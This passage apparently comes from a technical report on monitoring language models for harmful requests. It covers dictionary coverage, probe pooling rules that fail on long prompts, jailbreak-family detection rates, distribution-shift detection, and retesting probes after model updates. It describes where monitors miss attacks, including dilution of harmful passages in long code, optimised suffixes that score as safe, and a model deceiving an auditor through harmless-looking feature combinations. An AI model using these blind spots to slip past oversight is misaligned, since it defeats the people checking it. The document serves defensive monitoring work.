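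Current evidence strongly suggests that existing dictionaries don't meet the second requirement. They miss concepts that the model plainly has, and a second training run produces a substantially different set of features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) shows formally that a dictionary with fewer features than the layer has concepts must either omit some concepts or use one feature for several. Nobody knows how many concepts a large model has, so a developer can't check whether the dictionary is big enough. A low reconstruction error wouldn't show that it is, because omitting a feature that is active on one token in a billion adds almost nothing to the average error. The concepts of most concern, such as a plan to deceive a particular auditor, might well be that rare.

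Even if a developer had a dictionary with a feature for every common concept, a model could still express a rare concept by combining common ones. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which a model could represent with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State. Similarly, a model could represent lying to an auditor about its goal by combining features for "auditor", "false statement" and "goal", each of which is harmless on its own and needed for ordinary conversation. The developer would have to inspect combinations of features, and there are far too many to list.

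For this reason, finding a feature that represents deception, and showing by intervention that the model uses it to deceive, would be strong evidence of a problem, while finding no such feature is only weak evidence of safety. A developer can still look for a specific concept with a probe trained on labelled examples, which doesn't depend on the SAE having found that concept. Barez and colleagues recommend treating this kind of interpretability as one part of a layered defence rather than a guarantee, which seems right given these measurements.

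### A template for reporting coverage

A coverage report should begin with the monitor, the model, the false-positive budget, and the data used to train the monitor and set its threshold. It should then give a row for each kind of case. The example below uses Tehabsim and colleagues' results for MTK on Llama-3 at a 5% budget, for selected families. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated for this report by Wilson's method.

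| Kind of case | Cases | Alarms | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts from real users | 500 | 16 | 3.2% | 2.0–5.1% |
| AutoDAN | 500 | 478 | 96% | 93–97% |
| TAP | 50 | 46 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Zulu | 500 | 376 | 75% | 71–79% |
| PAP (GPT-3.5 version) | 19 | 13 | 68% | 46–85% |
| PAP (Llama-2 version) | 37 | 15 | 41% | 26–57% |
| SAA, with 850 different requests | 850 | 6 | 0.7% | 0.3–1.5% |
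| Attacks rewritten to evade MTK | 0 | – | Unknown | – |
| Families published since the test | 0 | – | Unknown | – |

MTK's average over all twelve original families was 74%, which alone would not reveal the result in the SAA row. The case counts matter because small families support only weak claims. With 19 cases, even a perfect score would show only that the monitor catches at least about 85% of that family, at 95% confidence. To claim at least 95%, a developer needs 59 independent cases with no misses, by the same rule that sets the minimum for a threshold. The intervals are also valid only if the cases are independent, so prompts that repeat one request should count as a group. They cover only chance variation within a family, not how the monitor would perform on a new family.

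For a broad concept such as deception, the rows should be kinds of deception, including those that have no test. A report on an SAE should add the variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction, the share of known concepts that have a feature, and the share of features that reappear in a second training run. Readers need the rows marked "unknown" to see where evidence is missing. If a safety case depends on the monitor catching an untested kind of attack, the assessor should assume that the monitor catches no attacks of that kind.

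## Testing on new kinds of input and detecting shift in use

Even a thorough coverage report goes out of date, because users start pasting in longer documents, switch languages or find new uses for a model. Any difference between a tool's development data and the data it receives in use is a distribution shift. A tool should keep working on unfamiliar input, and its operator should learn when it no longer does. These requirements need different tests, though people often treat them as one. A developer can check before release whether a probe works on new kinds of input by keeping whole kinds of data out of training and testing the probe on them. Detecting that the probe has stopped working requires a check that runs throughout deployment.

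### Why short-context probes failed on long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their training data were short prompts and conversations of several turns. They used a validation set of short attacks and ordinary short requests to choose thresholds and to pick the best of 100 training runs for each probe design. The test set added long prompts, known jailbreaks, and attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The ordinary short requests also differed between sets. The training requests came from one Google product, and the validation and test requests came from another. The validation set used only requests unrelated to coding, and the test set used only coding requests.

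The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code. To make long attacks, the researchers placed a harmful request at the start or end of a similar body of code, or just before its last repository. They made 2,147 such prompts but dropped 1,711 whose requests also appeared in the short training data, which left 436.

Nine bland tokens were enough to stop a probe that averages over tokens from detecting prompt A, so such a probe is unlikely to detect harmful passages in prompts this long. For example, the probe might give each token of a harmful passage a value of 5 and each ordinary token a value of −2, with the monitor raising an alarm when the average is above 0.

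| Text | Average of all tokens | Highest token | Highest average over ten consecutive tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful tokens and 20 ordinary ones | 1.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 20 harmful tokens among 900,000 | −1.9998 | 5 | 5 |
| 900,000 harmless tokens, one of which happens to score 5 | −2.0000 | 5 | −1.3 |

In the long text, the harmful passage raises the average by less than 0.0002. Harmless texts will differ from one another by far more than that, so no threshold on the average could detect the attack. The maximum stays at 5 however much code surrounds the passage.

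An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, only partly avoids this dilution. It first passes each activation through a small neural network to get a vector $y_j$, then computes

$$f = \sum_j a_j\, v^\top y_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q^\top y_j}}{\sum_k e^{q^\top y_k}}$$

where $q$ and $v$ are learned. The weights $a_j$ add up to 1 over the whole text. If $q^\top y_j$ is 5 higher for harmful tokens, each gets about 148 times the weight of an ordinary one, but 20 of them among 900,000 still share only 0.3% of the total.

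Kramár and colleagues therefore tried two other rules. MultiMax takes the highest value of $v^\top y_j$ anywhere in the text. The other rule computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. Both rules use several sets of learned weights, called heads.

Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely in longer prompts, because each token is another chance to exceed the threshold. If each harmless token has an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it, a 1,000-token prompt raises a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt does so 59% of the time. Averaging over ten tokens first reduces this risk, as the last row of the table shows.

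### What the new pooling rules fixed

The table gives test errors for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt as text and judged it. The weighted error combines the rows using the same weights the researchers used to choose their thresholds.

| Kind of test data | Earlier use | Average, linear | Attention | Window maximum | MultiMax, 20 heads | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
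| **False alarms** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary short requests | Training, validation | 1.1% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Training | 11% | 10% | 7% | 6% | 14% |
| Harmless security conversations | Training | 8% | 3% | 11% | 10% | 20% |
| Ordinary long requests | None | 0.5% | 0% | 1.2% | 82% | 0.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | | | | |
| Short attacks | Training, validation | 14% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 9% |
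| Attacks over several turns | Training | 63% | 36% | 26% | 21% | 14% |
| Long attacks | None | 99% | 88% | 3% | 0% | 6% |
| Known jailbreaks | None | 70% | 2% | 2% | 8% | 9% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | None | 48% | 43% | 42% | 39% | 21% |
| **Weighted error** | | 6.2% | 3.5% | 2.6% | 38% | 2.0% |

The window maximum reduced the share of long attacks missed from 88% to 3%, and false alarms on long harmless prompts rose only to 1.2%. MultiMax with 20 heads caught every long attack but flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts, so an assessor who looked only at missed attacks would have chosen an unusable monitor. The attention probe missed 1.3% of long attacks when trained on long prompts, but this raised the cost of training 22-fold.

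No pooling rule fixed every problem. The window-maximum probe still missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those rewritten as stories. Only 41 of the 3,175 training prompts were multi-turn attacks, which may explain part of the 26%. The researchers also knew that long prompts were a problem when they designed the new rules. They searched for further designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, and gave it errors on some long prompts as feedback. The results are good evidence that developers can fix a shift they have anticipated, but much weaker evidence about unanticipated shifts.

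An ordinary benchmark would probably not have exposed the problem. On standard safety datasets in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), probes that took a maximum had an average AUROC only 1.1 points higher than probes that took a mean. An assessor has to test inputs of different lengths to find a failure that depends on length.

Isolated words also cause false alarms in much shorter texts. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) found that probes relying on a few high-scoring tokens flagged harmless biology discussions that used sensitive terms. They instead averaged the scores of the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, and during training penalised uneven scores within harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this raised the true-positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes that also score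 text as the model writes it. Because the windows overlap, a harmful passage of 23 tokens can fill all eight, but the score of a shorter one would be partly diluted by the surrounding text.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

Kramár and colleagues' cascade used a language model, Gemini, only for prompts on which a probe was uncertain. Prompts with probe scores below a lower threshold passed, those with scores above an upper threshold raised an alarm, and Gemini classified the rest. To set the thresholds, they started by sending every prompt to Gemini, then let the probe classify the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring prompts wherever this avoided the most Gemini calls for the least added error. The error sometimes fell, because the probe correctly classified some prompts that Gemini got wrong.

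The probe alone cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. The share of prompts sent to Flash is about 8% in the paper's main text but about 3% in an appendix. If every prompt cost the same, sending 8% to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as using Flash alone, so the one-fiftieth figure must involve fewer or shorter prompts. An operator should measure the cost on its own traffic, where a few very long prompts could account for most of it.

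A cascade helps under distribution shift only if the probe is unsure about the new inputs and the language model handles them well, and neither is guaranteed. Flash missed 6% of the long attacks, but the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite missed 55%. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) reports a similar weakness in 15 language-model configurations built to detect unsafe text. Average detection fell from 76% to 25% as the researchers surrounded unsafe passages with more Wikipedia text, going from about 250 words to 32,000. When they instead filled the same length with copies of the unsafe passage, detection fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the drop came from dilution rather than length. Splitting long inputs into chunks and checking each one helped, though every extra chunk adds another chance of a false alarm.

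### Watching the scores for a change

An operator can look for shift without labels by comparing recent scores with earlier ones. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

$$D = \max_x \left|F_{\text{recent}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x)\right|$$

Here $F(x)$ is the share of scores at or below $x$. Suppose the monitor's alarm threshold is 0.65 and it has produced these scores:

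- Reference: 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.40
- Recent: 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.12, 0.22, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.50, 0.60

Nine of the ten reference scores are at or below 0.20, but only four of the ten recent scores are. This gap of 0.5 between the two proportions is the largest at any score, so $D = 0.5$. None of the 20 requests raised an alarm, so counting alarms would have shown no change.

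Two samples of ten from the same distribution differ by at least this much about 17% of the time, so a practical test needs more scores. A sliding-window test recalculates $D$ after each request, using the scores from, for example, the latest 100 requests. To allow for the repeated checks, the operator can run the test on whole streams of harmless requests, record the highest $D$ in each stream, and set the threshold near the top of those values.

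Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested this method on four text classifiers. The method uses only their scores, so it would work the same way for a probe. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful prompts or real jailbreaks. Leong ran 800 combinations of classifier, new kind of prompt, window size and random seed.

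A shift alarm eventually went off in all 800 streams. In 694 of them (86.8%), it went off after the change, and no alarm went off in a matching harmless stream. Since no shifts were missed, the other 106 were false alarms. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averaged over both window sizes, the delay ranged from 24 to 94 prompts across combinations of classifier and shift.

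Between 2% and 9.5% of the harmless 500-prompt streams raised a false alarm, depending on the classifier. These figures may understate the true rates, because the streams shared prompts with the data used to set the thresholds. Even at 2%, a service with a million requests a day, or 2,000 such streams, would get about 40 false shift alarms daily. Leong also tested one classifier on a more varied mix of harmless traffic, including creative writing and code. Its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%, then fell to 2.6% after he recalibrated the threshold on that mix.

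The short delays reflect an abrupt change from harmless traffic to mostly harmful prompts. In a simulation with a constant share of shifted requests, the KS test detected at least 80% of shifts only when that share was at least 20%. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, did so at 4%, after about 930 requests. But on varied harmless traffic, CUSUM raised false alarms in 6.6% of streams in one run and nearly all of them in another. Neither method would be likely to detect a rise in harmful requests from ten in a million to 100 in a million.

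### Adapting automatically after a shift

Leong also tested an automatic response to the alarm using conformal prediction, which replaces a single verdict with a set of labels that should contain the true one at a chosen rate, here 90%. For each labelled calibration case, the system computes one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. With 300 cases, the cut-off is the 271st smallest of these values. For a new request, the system computes the same value for each possible label and includes every label at or below the cut-off. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system abstains.

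The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the calibration cases. After an alarm, Leong's system gave more weight to calibration cases that looked like the new traffic, which was meant to restore the guarantee. The table shows how often the set contained the true label, without and with this reweighting.

| Classifier | Real jailbreaks | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Prompts with an optimised suffix |
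|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82.5% → 98.5% | 39.5% → 78.5% | 58.5% → 60.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 79% → 81% | 36.5% → 37% | 90% → 90% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 54% → 56% | 17.5% → 19% | 63% → 73% |
| ShieldGemma | 69% → 76.5% | 19% → 19.5% | 47% → 53% |

The rate had fallen below 90% in 11 of the 12 combinations, and reweighting restored it in only one. Even that result may have little practical value, because Leong didn't measure how often the system abstained by listing both labels, and a system that always does this is right 100% of the time.

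The weights came from a second classifier that learned to tell old inputs from new ones by their internal representations. These representations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and with only a few hundred examples the second classifier often separated the groups perfectly. When it did, every calibration case looked equally unlike the new traffic and got the same minimum weight, so the reweighting had no effect. Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions raised the rate on real jailbreaks to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 89.5% for ShieldGemma.

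The test was also unusually hard on the method, because every calibration case was harmless and every new case was harmful. Reweighting harmless examples can't reveal how the classifier scores harmful ones. The results are a reason to check automatic adaptation before trusting it, but they don't show that it would fail with suitable calibration data.

### Why fresh labels are still necessary

Scores can change whether performance improves, worsens or stays the same. In one of Leong's conditions, the new prompts were meant to hide harmful passages inside long texts, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters, so 200 of the 300 prompts contained nothing harmful. The shift alarm still went off because the scores had changed, but an operator who assumed an attack would have been wrong about most of the prompts.

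Missing a real shift is more dangerous than raising a false alarm. When Leong used attacks optimised to make DeBERTa score them as safe, the shift test missed them in 38 of 40 runs because their scores looked like those of ordinary requests. The experiment used only 22 attack prompts, but the test can fail in the same way whenever attacks produce ordinary-looking scores. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that a change in inputs doesn't by itself identify its cause, and that labels for recent cases often arrive late or not at all.

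| What changes | Scores | Error rates | Labels that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attacks of a kind the monitor catches | Rise | Unchanged | Flagged requests |
| More harmless questions that resemble attacks | Rise | More false alarms | Flagged requests |
| New attacks that look ordinary to the monitor | Hardly change | More misses | Unflagged requests |
| The operator's definition of harm | Unchanged | Either may rise | Old cases, relabelled under the new definition |

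Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, define a harmful shift as one that raises a model's average error above its original level by more than a set tolerance. To reduce the number of human labels needed, they have another model label most cases and use a small human-labelled sample to correct its bias. Suppose a language model labels 10,000 requests, and the monitor disagrees with 4% of those labels. On 200 other requests, the monitor disagrees with 3% of the language model's labels and 6% of the human labels. The corrected estimate of the monitor's error rate is 4% + 6% − 3% = 7%. The method limits false alarms however poor the language model's labels are, as long as the human-labelled cases are a random sample of the traffic.

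Overall error is the wrong measure when harm is rare. If ten requests in a million are harmful, missing them all adds only 0.001 percentage points to a monitor's error. Randomly sampling unflagged requests won't help much either, since a sample of 600 would contain a harmful one less than 1% of the time. To measure misses, the operator has to make test cases, for example by putting known attacks into the new kind of input, as Kramár and colleagues did with code.

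### What to do when the shift alarm fires

Sandoval and Topcu (*Regime-Conditional Verification*, 2026) tested a repair procedure on Llama Guard 3, with probes that read its activations and correct its verdicts. They mixed new kinds of harmful content into recorded traffic until a shift alarm fired. They then labelled 300 fresh cases, retrained the probes, and tested them on 300 others. A repair passed if the detection and false-alarm rates were both within five percentage points of their levels before the shift. If it failed, they labelled more cases, up to 1,200 for retraining. If that also failed, the remaining option was to retrain Llama Guard itself.

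Of 100 simulated shifts, 79 ended in an accepted repair, which took a median of 600 labels. But the new probes detected more than the old ones in only 44 of those 79 cases, so many of the alarms may not have required retraining. The test against the pass mark was also imprecise, because the measured detection rate had a standard error of three to seven percentage points. The procedure would be harder to use on real traffic, because 300 random requests would probably include no harmful ones.

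An operator can adapt the procedure as follows:

1. Keep the monitor running and widen the range of scores that go to a second check, provided that check works on the new kind of input.
2. Compare recent requests with the reference by length, language, topic and product, and find out whether the monitored model has changed, which calls for separate tests.
3. Label random samples of flagged and unflagged requests, and add known attacks rewritten in the new form. Resetting the threshold for a 1% budget again takes about 300 independent harmless cases.
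4. If the error rates are still acceptable, leave the monitor alone. If a new threshold brings both rates back, change only that. Otherwise, retrain the probe or change how it combines tokens.
5. Test any repair on labelled cases that played no part in it, including the old kinds of input. With a detection rate near 80%, it takes about 400 harmful cases to get the standard error down to two points.
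6. Update the shift test's reference scores only after people have checked the new traffic, or undetected attacks will become part of what the test treats as normal.

Some labelling should continue even when no alarm fires. Sandoval and Topcu introduced new kinds of harm one after another, updating the reference each time, and two of the later kinds raised no alarm. Because only an alarm triggered labelling, their procedure could not show whether those two shifts had caused problems.

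## Retesting after the monitored model is updated

A probe's error rates can change when developers fine-tune the monitored model, compress it to save memory or replace it with a successor, even if users keep sending the same prompts. The probe's weights and threshold don't change, but the same prompt now produces different activations.

Suppose an update adds (1, 0) to every activation. In the example monitor with $w = (2, -1)$, $b = -1$ and a threshold of 0.65, the score of the harmless prompt B rises from 0.27 to 0.73, which causes a false alarm. If the update adds (1, 2) instead, the activations move more than twice as far, but no score changes, because a linear probe responds only to movement along $w$ and $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$.

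Neither update changes the AUROC, because every case keeps its rank. Other updates shift the scores of harmful and harmless cases by different amounts, which can make the probe worse at separating them. An operator has to test for both problems, since a new threshold fixes only the first.

### When the probe gets worse at ranking

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested probes on two open-weight models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan trained five probes for each of these four targets at each of six layers, then applied them unchanged after 12 kinds of update. Some compressed versions of Gemma weren't available, which left 2,520 of the 2,880 planned results.

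Five of the updates were forms of quantisation, which compresses a model by storing its numbers in fewer bits. Depending on the method, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 0.8% to 3.3% of results, and it never ended below 0.70. The other seven used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of additional weights. AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% to 54% of these results and ended below 0.70 in 14%. The highest figure, 54%, came from fine-tuning a quantised model, although the same quantisation alone rarely lowered AUROC by that much.

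The main grid has seven fine-tuning conditions but only four separate fine-tunes of each model, so the results behind these percentages are not all independent. The other three conditions merged the additional weights from three of those fine-tunes into the model. Merging hardly changes what the model computes, and nearly the same probes failed with or without it.

AUROC also fell more often for some targets than for others, dropping by at least 0.05 in 57% of results for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may partly explain the 57%. But fine-tuning on refusals left the refusal probes fairly stable, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily degrade the probe for it.

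A small fall in AUROC can also come with a larger fall in the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. For high-stakes situations, the median fall in AUROC was 0.014, but the median true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points.

The updated models still contained the information that the old probes used. Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cases, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Fine-tuning had apparently moved the information away from the direction that the old probes measured.

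### When the threshold fails but the ranking holds

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied how a model update affects a probe's threshold. They trained probes for harmful prompts on the older version of each model and set a threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then ran the same test prompts through the newer version, with the probe and threshold unchanged. They ran 18 of these tests, covering 16 public updates to models of up to 9 billion parameters.

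The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the tests, fell by more than half in one, and stayed between those limits in seven. The table gives six of the results. "Base" models are trained only to predict text, and "chat" models are also trained as assistants.

| Update | FPR after ÷ FPR before | TPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to chat | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
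| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to first stage of chat training | 5.9 | 71.0% → 89.8% | 0.973 → 0.976 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, both chat | 1.2 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 0.978 → 0.977 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 to v0.2, both chat | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher than these figures imply because it averages the ratios from 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts.) For a service with a million requests a day, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 a day to about 151,000.

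AUROC fell by only 0.0058 in that test, and no other test showed a larger change. Under Duan's criteria, a probe is stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends below 0.70, so none of the 18 counted as stale. The updates moved harmful and harmless scores together, so the ranking hardly changed.

The updates had much the same effect as lowering the threshold, so the higher true-positive rates in the first four rows don't mean that the probes improved. When Shire and Kim raised Mistral's threshold to restore a 1% false-positive rate, the true-positive rate fell to 35.1%, slightly below its original level.

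The last row is more worrying because detection halved while false alarms almost disappeared, which an operator might mistake for an improvement. Only one of the 18 tests had this result, so the tests give little evidence of how common the problem is.

Eight of the ten large rises came from Shire and Kim's first nine tests, which all started from a base model. Nearly all of the other nine tests started from a chat model. This could mean that updates to chat models are safer, but the researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups. They cite a concurrent study that also found smaller threshold shifts in models already trained for chat.

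Even a short fine-tune can make a threshold produce far more false positives than intended. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral-7B for 25 steps on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety preferences. At the worst layer, the false-positive rate reached 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times after 25 steps on general instructions. Training for 100 or 400 steps raised the rate less than training for 25. Each result comes from a single training run, so the exact figures may not repeat.

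These fine-tunes reduced AUROC by a median of about 0.009, far less than the 0.037 that Duan found for LoRA. The studies used different models, data and targets, and Shire and Kim don't know which difference explains the gap. An assessor should be prepared for either kind of damage.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* concluded that probes trained on base models could be reused on their successors, largely because AUROC on its main test set changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. But on the distilled successors, which were trained on a stronger model's written reasoning, the probes flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming prompts at their default threshold, up from 29–42% on the base models.

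In the same paper, the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, and the angle did not predict the change in AUROC. Overall similarity between old and new activations is no better a predictor of performance. Shire and Kim measured a similarity of at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer between Llama-3 and Llama-3.1, yet the false-positive rate tripled after the update.

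### Why a small shift can multiply false alarms

Shire and Kim explain most of the change using only the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. If these were $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ before the update and are $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ after it, the model turns each old score $s$ into

$$\tilde{s} = \mu_1 + (s-\mu_0)\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_0}$$

and counts how many of the new scores reach the old threshold.

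Suppose scores for harmless prompts follow a normal distribution. A threshold with a 1% false-positive rate is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. If an update raises the mean by half a standard deviation, the threshold is 1.83 standard deviations above the new mean, and 3.4% of harmless prompts score above it. The table shows this and three other changes.

| Change in harmless scores | FPR that was 1% | FPR that was 5% |
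|---|---|---|
| Mean rises by half a standard deviation | 3.4% | 12.6% |
| Spread grows by 20% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Both | 6.4% | 17.0% |
| Mean falls by half a standard deviation | 0.24% | 1.6% |

The same shift raises a 1% false-positive rate by a larger factor than a 5% rate, because a normal distribution thins out faster the further you go from its mean. Shire and Kim's results fit this pattern. The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 tests when thresholds were set for 1%, but in only five when they were set for 5%.

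The researchers recorded predictions about the model's accuracy before scoring 63 combinations of update and layer. The model matched the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the combinations, but many of these rates had barely changed and were easy to match. Among the 22 rates that had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the model matched 77%, while a version that ignored the spread matched 41%. The model can explain changes but can't forecast them, because it needs scores from after the update.

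### Which checks catch the damage

Shire and Kim compared several checks on 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer. They counted a combination as damaged if its false-positive rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half on harmless prompts that the checks had not used. On average, about 103 of the 156 were damaged.

| Check | Stored data it needs | Damaged cases caught | Undamaged cases cleared |
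|---|---|---|---|
| Duan's AUROC criteria | Labelled harmful and harmless prompts | 1.9% | 100% |
| Rate estimated from the mean and spread, assuming normal scores | Harmless prompts | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Recount of harmless prompts at or above the threshold | Harmless prompts | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on harmless scores | Harmless prompts | 96.6% | 54.3% |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test caught the most damage but also flagged almost half of the undamaged cases, because it responds to changes anywhere in the scores, including far below the threshold. The estimate and the recount did about equally well. The recount is probably the better default, since it is easier to explain and does not assume that scores are normally distributed.

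The recount can still be wrong by chance. If the true rate is 1%, 1,000 harmless prompts should produce about ten alarms, give or take three. Testing 5,000 prompts should produce about 50, give or take seven, which makes a doubling of the rate much easier to recognise.

A check that uses only harmless prompts cannot detect a fall in the scores of harmful ones. AUROC can reveal this kind of damage, so an operator also needs a test on labelled harmful prompts.

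### What each repair restores

The simplest repair is to run stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set a new threshold for the probe. In Shire and Kim's nine base-model tests, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Changing the threshold doesn't improve the probe itself, so the true-positive rate may end up lower than before the update.

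An operator without stored prompts might instead use live traffic to set the threshold, flagging the same share of requests as before. This worked when the share of harmful requests stayed at 1%. When it rose to 5%, the threshold rose too, and the true-positive rate dropped to between 20% and 32%.

Updating the probe's standardisation is also risky. Before scoring, Shire and Kim's probes subtract the average activation of their training prompts, half of which were harmful. If the operator replaces that average with one from traffic that is 99% harmless, the probe treats ordinary requests as midway between harmless and harmful. This raised the false-positive rate to between 5 and 24 times its target, which was worse than making no repair in eight of the nine tests.

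Realignment tries to undo how the update moved the activations. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both versions of the model and fits a map $A$ that takes each new activation $x$ close to the old one. The old probe is then applied to $Ax$ instead of $x$. Duan tried this on 216 cases, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The criterion was lenient, since a probe only had to recover half of its lost AUROC or get back above 0.70. But probes for personal information, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUROC, returned almost exactly to their original level.

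Realignment did not reliably restore the threshold. Shire and Kim tried it in 27 tests, the 18 above and nine on their own fine-tunes, and fitted the map in two ways. The false-positive rate was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests when they used ridge regression, and in 13 when they limited the map to rotation. A developer who realigns activations should therefore set a new threshold afterwards.

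| Repair | Data needed | What it restores | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Harmless prompts | False-positive rate | Any loss in ranking |
| Realignment | Unlabelled prompts, run through both versions | Most or all of the lost AUROC | Threshold often wrong |
| Retraining the probe | Labelled examples | Nearly all of the lost AUROC | Needs a new threshold |
| Relative representations, adopted before the update | Unlabelled anchor examples | Prevents much of the AUROC loss | Threshold untested |

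Retraining a probe that detects harmful requests may require little new labelling. Whether a prompt asks for something harmful doesn't depend on the model, so the developer can run the original labelled prompts through the new version and train the probe on the resulting activations. A probe for the model's own behaviour, such as deception, is harder to retrain because the new version may behave differently on the same prompts, and people have to label its answers again.

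### Building probes that survive updates

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. With $k$ anchors $a_1, \ldots, a_k$, the probe receives $k$ angles:

$$r_i(x) = \arccos\left(\frac{h(x)\cdot h(a_i)}{\|h(x)\|\,\|h(a_i)\|}\right)$$

Here $h(x)$ joins the activations from several layers into one vector. Two models may have activations of different sizes, but each produces one angle per anchor, so the same probe can read both.

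Two Qwen2.5 models were fine-tuned on refusals to test how well anchored probes work after an update. Ordinary probes lost 4.8 to 9.8 points of AUROC (on a scale of 0 to 100), while anchored probes lost 0.1 to 4.2. Some of this difference may come from combining six layers rather than from using angles. Anchored probes that read a single layer lost 4 to 13 points, and on the larger model they did worse than ordinary probes. Recomputing the anchors' activations with the updated model did not consistently improve the results.

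The method can also work on an entirely different model. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on one model and applied them to others, and on average the probes kept at least 85% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded chance. Ordinary probes did no better than chance on trivia questions when moved between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations are the same size.

Sometimes the transfer fails completely. A probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem had an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, while one trained on that model reached 0.79. The operator would have needed labelled results from the new model to discover this. Performance losses were also larger at a false-positive rate of 10% than AUROC indicated. Anchored probes may let a developer avoid retraining after every update, but the developer still needs to test them each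 time.

### A retest for each release

An operator has to keep the test prompts, because scores from the old model can't show how the new one will respond. The operator also has to protect the prompts and their labels from tampering. The retest should be complete before users get access to the new version.

1. Treat any change to the model's weights, number format, prompt template or settings as a new release. In three of Shire and Kim's tests, the prompt format changed along with the weights, and they could not separate the two effects.
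2. Run the stored harmless prompts through the new version and count the alarms at the old threshold, by kind of prompt as well as overall. After the Phi update in the table, the overall false-positive rate rose by only a fifth, but the probe flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous 2.2 times as often.
3. Run the labelled target cases, and report AUROC and the true-positive rate for each kind. If the monitor predicts the model's own behaviour, collect and label new answers first.
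4. If both error rates are still acceptable, keep the monitor as it is. If only the threshold has failed, set a new one with the same quantile rule as before. If AUROC has fallen too far, retrain the probe or realign the activations, and then set a new threshold.
5. Test the repaired monitor on harmless and target cases that played no part in the repair. If it no longer catches the required share of targets, delay the release or use another monitor.

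When there are too many monitors to test at once, the operator can start with fine-tuned versions of the model and with targets that have proved fragile. Duan also trained a predictor to identify which probes would lose the most AUROC, using only information available before testing the update. Checking the 30% of cases that the predictor ranked riskiest caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than using simpler rankings.

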